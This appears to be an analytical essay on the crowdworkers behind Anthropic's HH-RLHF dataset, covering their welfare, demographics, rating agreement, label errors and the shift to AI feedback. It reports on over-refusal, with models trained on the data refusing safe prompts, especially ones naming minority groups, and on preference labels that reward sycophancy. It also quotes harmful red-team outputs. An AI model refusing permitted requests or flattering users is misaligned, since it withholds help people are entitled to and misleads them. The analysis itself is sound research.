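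This is still mostly an argument from analogy, but it shows another gap in Anthropic's evidence. Only two survey items, "ashamed" and "hostile", might have detected this strain, and the published answers come from people who were reading attacks rather than writing them.

Many of the protective tools researchers have tested would also have been little use to Anthropic's workers. Blurring a picture, removing its colour or muting a video can make it easier to bear, but workers have to read a paragraph to judge it. Anthropic's preview was a sensible substitute because it let reviewers see a little of the text before deciding whether to read the rest.

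Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people in universities and industry who design such tasks for crowdwork platforms, and asked them how they decide whether to warn workers about risks to their wellbeing. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, publications and referrals.

The designers had no shared standard, so they relied on their own sense of what would upset someone, and their warnings varied widely. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data. Their organisations encouraged ethical gestures but rarely held anyone accountable for the result. Prolific, an MTurk competitor popular with researchers, asks designers whether a study contains disturbing content, while MTurk gives them less guidance.

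By this standard, Anthropic did well on disclosure. It gave workers specific warnings before they agreed to the task, and it consulted people with relevant experience.

Anthropic was more typical in how it checked for harm afterwards. The designers Qian and colleagues interviewed often inferred harm from indirect signals once a task was over, and the published evidence on Anthropic's MTurk attackers is also indirect. Silence or cheerful messages are weak evidence that a task was harmless, because workers who hope for more tasks have a reason not to complain, and those who have left have little reason to write in.

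### Anthropic's current standards

Anthropic now describes its treatment of crowdworkers in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, workers still choose between responses, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial tests, but Anthropic engages them through "data work platforms". Anthropic says it will work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and are committed to "safe workplace practices regardless of location".

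The platforms must also follow Anthropic's "crowd worker wellness standards", which are part of its procurement contracts. A contractual duty is potentially stronger than the advice Anthropic gave attackers in 2022, since a client can enforce it. But the paragraph doesn't set out the standards, give a minimum rate of pay or report how workers are doing. The red-team paper gave readers much more information, despite the gaps in its survey.

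Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the opening section, where the September card covers crowdworkers.

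## What the data show about the workers' judgments

Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, so the labels in HH-RLHF depend on who the workers were. Bai and colleagues sent an anonymous demographic survey to the select workers, who regularly got high-priority tasks, and the general group, who mostly did red teaming.

| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
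|---|---|---|
| Female | 60 (52.2%) | 13 (46.4%) |
| Male | 54 (47.0%) | 15 (53.6%) |
| Heterosexual | 94 (81.7%) | 25 (89.3%) |
| Aged 18–24 | 0 | 2 (7.1%) |
| Aged 25–44 | 68 (59.1%) | 23 (82.1%) |
| Aged 45 or over | 45 (39.1%) | 3 (10.7%) |
| White | 94 (81.7%) | 19 (67.9%) |
| Black | 10 (8.7%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Asian | 3 (2.6%) | 3 (10.7%) |
| Hispanic | 1 (0.9%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Another ethnicity | 6 (5.2%) | 4 (14.3%) |
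| At least a college degree | 74 (64.3%) | 20 (71.4%) |
| Graduate or professional degree (included above) | 12 (10.4%) | 4 (14.3%) |
| No disability | 106 (92.2%) | 25 (89.3%) |

Ganguli and colleagues also report these figures for the 115 general workers, presenting them as their survey of the red team. They write that 79% were white and 66% had at least a college degree, but the figures in their table give 81.7% and 64.3%. They probably calculated the percentages in the text from both groups together, since 113 of all 143 respondents were white (79.0%) and 94 had a degree (65.7%).

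The workers were twice as likely to have a degree as the US population, where the figure is 32.9%. Ganguli and colleagues call white people "slightly over-represented" compared with the Census figure of 75.8%, but the gap is probably larger. The Census figure includes many Hispanic people who identify as white, while this survey listed Hispanic as a separate answer, and only two of the 143 respondents chose it.

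The people who answered the survey may not be the ones who produced most of the data. About 50 workers, or 15% of the red team, made roughly 80% of the attacks. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell how many of those 50 filled it in, or whether workers from different backgrounds judged harm differently. To check whether a few prolific or unusually skilled attackers had distorted their comparison of the models, Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's ability and adjusted for it. Their main results held.

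### How often people agreed

Bai and colleagues checked the workers' choices against those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 comparisons. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor compared with similar projects, and suspect that these comparisons were harder than average.

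This does not mean that the workers were wrong 37% of the time, because the researchers could be wrong too. Suppose each comparison has a better response, both groups pick it with the same probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. Then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.755$$

On these assumptions, each group was right about three times in four. Another result suggests that the workers' choices reflected better judgment than the 63% agreement implies. The largest preference model, which Anthropic had trained to predict those choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Individual mistakes probably cancelled out in training, which is roughly the "wisdom of the crowd" effect Bai and colleagues had hoped for.

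For the red-team data, Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks from 0 to 4, the scale the attackers had used for their own work. The measure was Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if they gave the same mix of ratings at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

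Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among raters, was 0.32 for the attacker and all three reviewers. It ignores the order of the ratings, so a 3 against a 4 counts as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 4. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success, kappa rose to 0.49. It reached 0.55 among the reviewers alone, so the attackers apparently judged their own work somewhat differently from the reviewers.

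Attackers rated about 35% of attacks as successful. If that rate also held for the reviewed attacks, two people would agree by chance about 55% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they actually agreed about 77% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues call the agreement "poor to fair". Neither paper reports how often two workers preferred the same response in a comparison, which would be more informative about the labels used to train the models.

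### Hard choices or weak instructions?

Agreement may have been low because many of the choices were hard. Anthropic's final preference model predicted 74% of choices correctly in the base data, 70% in the rejection-sampling data and 67% in the online data. The models were improving over these stages, and choosing between two good answers is harder than choosing between a good one and a bad one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that the two responses in each HH-RLHF comparison were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another preference dataset.

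Some judgments also needed expertise. Ganguli and colleagues point out that someone who knows no chemistry can't easily judge how harmful instructions for making methamphetamine are. An incorrect recipe may look as dangerous to them as a correct one.

The other explanation is that Anthropic gave too little guidance, especially on harm, which it left undefined. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled 6,501 preferences from HH-RLHF by the human values in them. After several rounds of discussion, and using a shared codebook, they reached an agreement of 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. This shows that people can label these conversations consistently, but naming the values in a text is a different task from choosing the better of two responses. A shared codebook also produces agreement on its own categories, which may not be the best ones.

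Clear instructions did not always work either. Anthropic told workers to be suspicious of web links and never to reward false statements, but Bai and colleagues found that the workers often preferred responses with broken links. This is a fault in the labels, since a worker could have checked a link in seconds.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the published data can't show how much each contributed. It would help to know how often a worker made the same choice when shown the same pair twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check for this consistency before they treat answers as preferences. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody can run this test on Anthropic's comparison files because the files don't identify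 the workers.

### The effect of choosing the more harmful response

Because red-team conversations continued from the more harmful response, the data contain few good replies to a user who keeps pushing, and the preference model learned to score a flat refusal highly. During reinforcement learning, the assistant soon received harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the workers' data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the normal range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the assistant too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

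More data of the same kind would not have solved this problem, because models easily learn to refuse and a refusal is hard to improve on. The researchers partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted, since preference models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models learned better from a mixture of the two.

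The workers were not at fault here. Someone who followed the red-team instructions perfectly would have produced the same gap in the data.

### What the workers had to choose between

Chehbouni and colleagues carried out the most detailed independent audit of the dataset. They read 400 conversations from the harmlessness data to develop categories, then labelled a random 10% sample, about 4,200 conversations, according to the final response marked as preferred.

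| Category | Share | What the preferred response did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to answer, for example with nonsense or by repeating the question |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions |

In one unhelpful example, a user asks for a list of perverse words and the assistant replies with the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>". In a harmful example, the user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the assistant suggests buying a slave on the dark web.

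Categories like these are partly subjective. When Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 400 conversations twice, agreement between the two sets of labels was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, about the same as among Anthropic's reviewers. But each category's share of the conversations barely changed, so the overall results don't depend much on who did the labelling.

They also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on the whole harmlessness set, with similar results. This adds little evidence, because the classifier learned from the same judgments. It was right about 80% of the time on harmful and unhelpful responses, but only 52% of the time on acceptable ones.

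The workers compared two responses, while Chehbouni and colleagues judged the preferred one on its own, so the 43.7% is not an error rate for the workers. In one example, a detective asks about framing a homeless man for murder. One response suggests framing a different homeless person, and the other suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. A worker had to call one of these more harmful, and the other became the "harmless" example. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". They assume that the rejected response was always worse, but they would have had to label both responses to find out how often workers chose wrongly.

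Better instructions would not have improved the responses the workers had to choose between. Annotators for BeaverTails, a later dataset that drew on Anthropic's red-team data, checked answers against 14 categories of harm. Even so, Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of its preferred answers were harmful.

But the lack of a definition did affect the attacks. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the workers' prompts into ten groups, most were clearly about harm, such as theft, violence, drugs and racist language, but one consisted of irrelevant prompts, including a question about whether time only flows forward. Irrelevant prompts, such as a question about alphabet soup, have the same weight in the files as requests for help with violent crime.

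### Unequal treatment of demographic groups

The workers' choice of topics also affected which groups of people appear in the data. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness data. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups with harmful requests.

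To test this, the researchers trained three older models without extensive prior safety training: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained each one on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on a version without the prompts that contained the identity terms. The filter removed about 4% of the training pairs. They then gave the models 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, and counted refusals.

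| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
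| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The models learned to refuse from the harmlessness data, but some of the replies counted as refusals only expressed confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches "I'm sorry, I don't understand". When someone asked how to end a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data gave this kind of confused reply. It probably learned to do so from the many unhelpful responses marked as preferred in the dataset.

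In a second test, Chehbouni and colleagues put each identity term into the same 25 safe prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts mentioning African Americans and 88% of those mentioning Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Only the identity terms differed, so they must account for the gaps.

The filtering experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. Filtering lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by about 11 points, but it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by 12, so the model may have become less cautious overall. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. All three models are very small by current standards, and larger models may distinguish identity terms from hostile requests more easily.

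These gaps can arise even if every label is correct. They come from letting people attack whatever they liked without balancing the topics afterwards.

### How later papers used the data

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 papers that cite the HH paper, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety. Most cited the work as background or used the dataset as a benchmark for training methods. The published list has only 16 papers that used the data, eight for safety work and eight to test optimisation methods.

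About half of the surveyed papers mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues object that many treat it as an unavoidable result of making models safer, when some of it comes from this dataset. The objection is fair, since Bai and colleagues had blamed part of the problem on asking workers to choose the more harmful response. A model that mistakenly refuses a harmless question because it mentions Muslims is less helpful but no safer.

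### How many labels are wrong?

*RLTHF* (2025) tried to estimate how many of the labels are errors. It trained a reward model, another name for a preference model, on the original labels and found that the model disagreed with 25% of them. It then reversed those labels and reports that models trained on the changed data did better overall. This suggests that many of the reversed labels were wrong, though a model can also disagree with a worker's unusual but reasonable choice.

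*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a higher estimate, flagging 125,334 of 321,600 samples (38.97%). That total is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the training set, so the paper apparently counts the two responses in each pair separately.

An error rate of 39% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge of quality would match only 61% of them. Anthropic's preference model matched 67% to 74% of the labels held out from its training. The rate of random error must be lower, unless many of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as a preference for confident answers.

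*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* deliberately reversed labels in several datasets to test the effect on training. As more labels were reversed, predictions for HH-RLHF moved towards 50–50 faster than those for most of the other datasets, which may mean that HH-RLHF had more labelling errors to begin with.

For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), annotators checked 50 examples for factual accuracy and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. The sample is small, and the result mostly reflects the models that wrote the answers, since a worker could not pick a correct answer if both contained a factual error.

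### Did workers reward agreement with their own views?

The worker who wrote each conversation also chose between the responses, so they could favour answers that agreed with them. This could teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimates how well 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, predicted which of two responses workers chose in the helpfulness data. Other things being equal, workers somewhat preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though workers also favored truthful responses.

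The "user" in these conversations was a paid worker who may have been playing a part, so the views in the text were not necessarily the worker's own. Agreeing with a user who is right is also appropriate, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a re-analysis of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, accounts for this by considering whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. So workers rewarded agreement to some extent, but much of that may have been good judgment.

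### The move to AI feedback

Anthropic had planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers chose the best response. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described the company's method for training without human harmlessness labels. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harm, and a language model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model then compared pairs of responses, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Its choices replaced the workers' harmlessness choices in training the preference model.

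The new preference model still relied on crowdworkers for helpfulness, using 135,296 human comparisons, alongside 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The prompts for the AI comparisons included 42,496 that people had written while red teaming.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave four reasons for the change:

- They wanted to study how AI could help people supervise other AI systems, which may become necessary as models match or exceed human abilities.
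- They wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a harmful request. They say the earlier one was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.
- Anyone can read a short list of principles, but nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of labels add up to.
- They could change the assistant's goals without collecting new human labels each time.

Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained with AI labels to models trained on the earlier human labels. But these workers had been told to favour a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the workers who produced the earlier labels had not. Anthropic had also switched to workers from another company, Surge AI, for these tests. The comparison therefore favoured the new method, and it doesn't show whether AI labels would work better than human labels collected under the new instructions.

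The change also moved decisions about harm from crowdworkers to a few researchers, who say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. The researchers thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles later.
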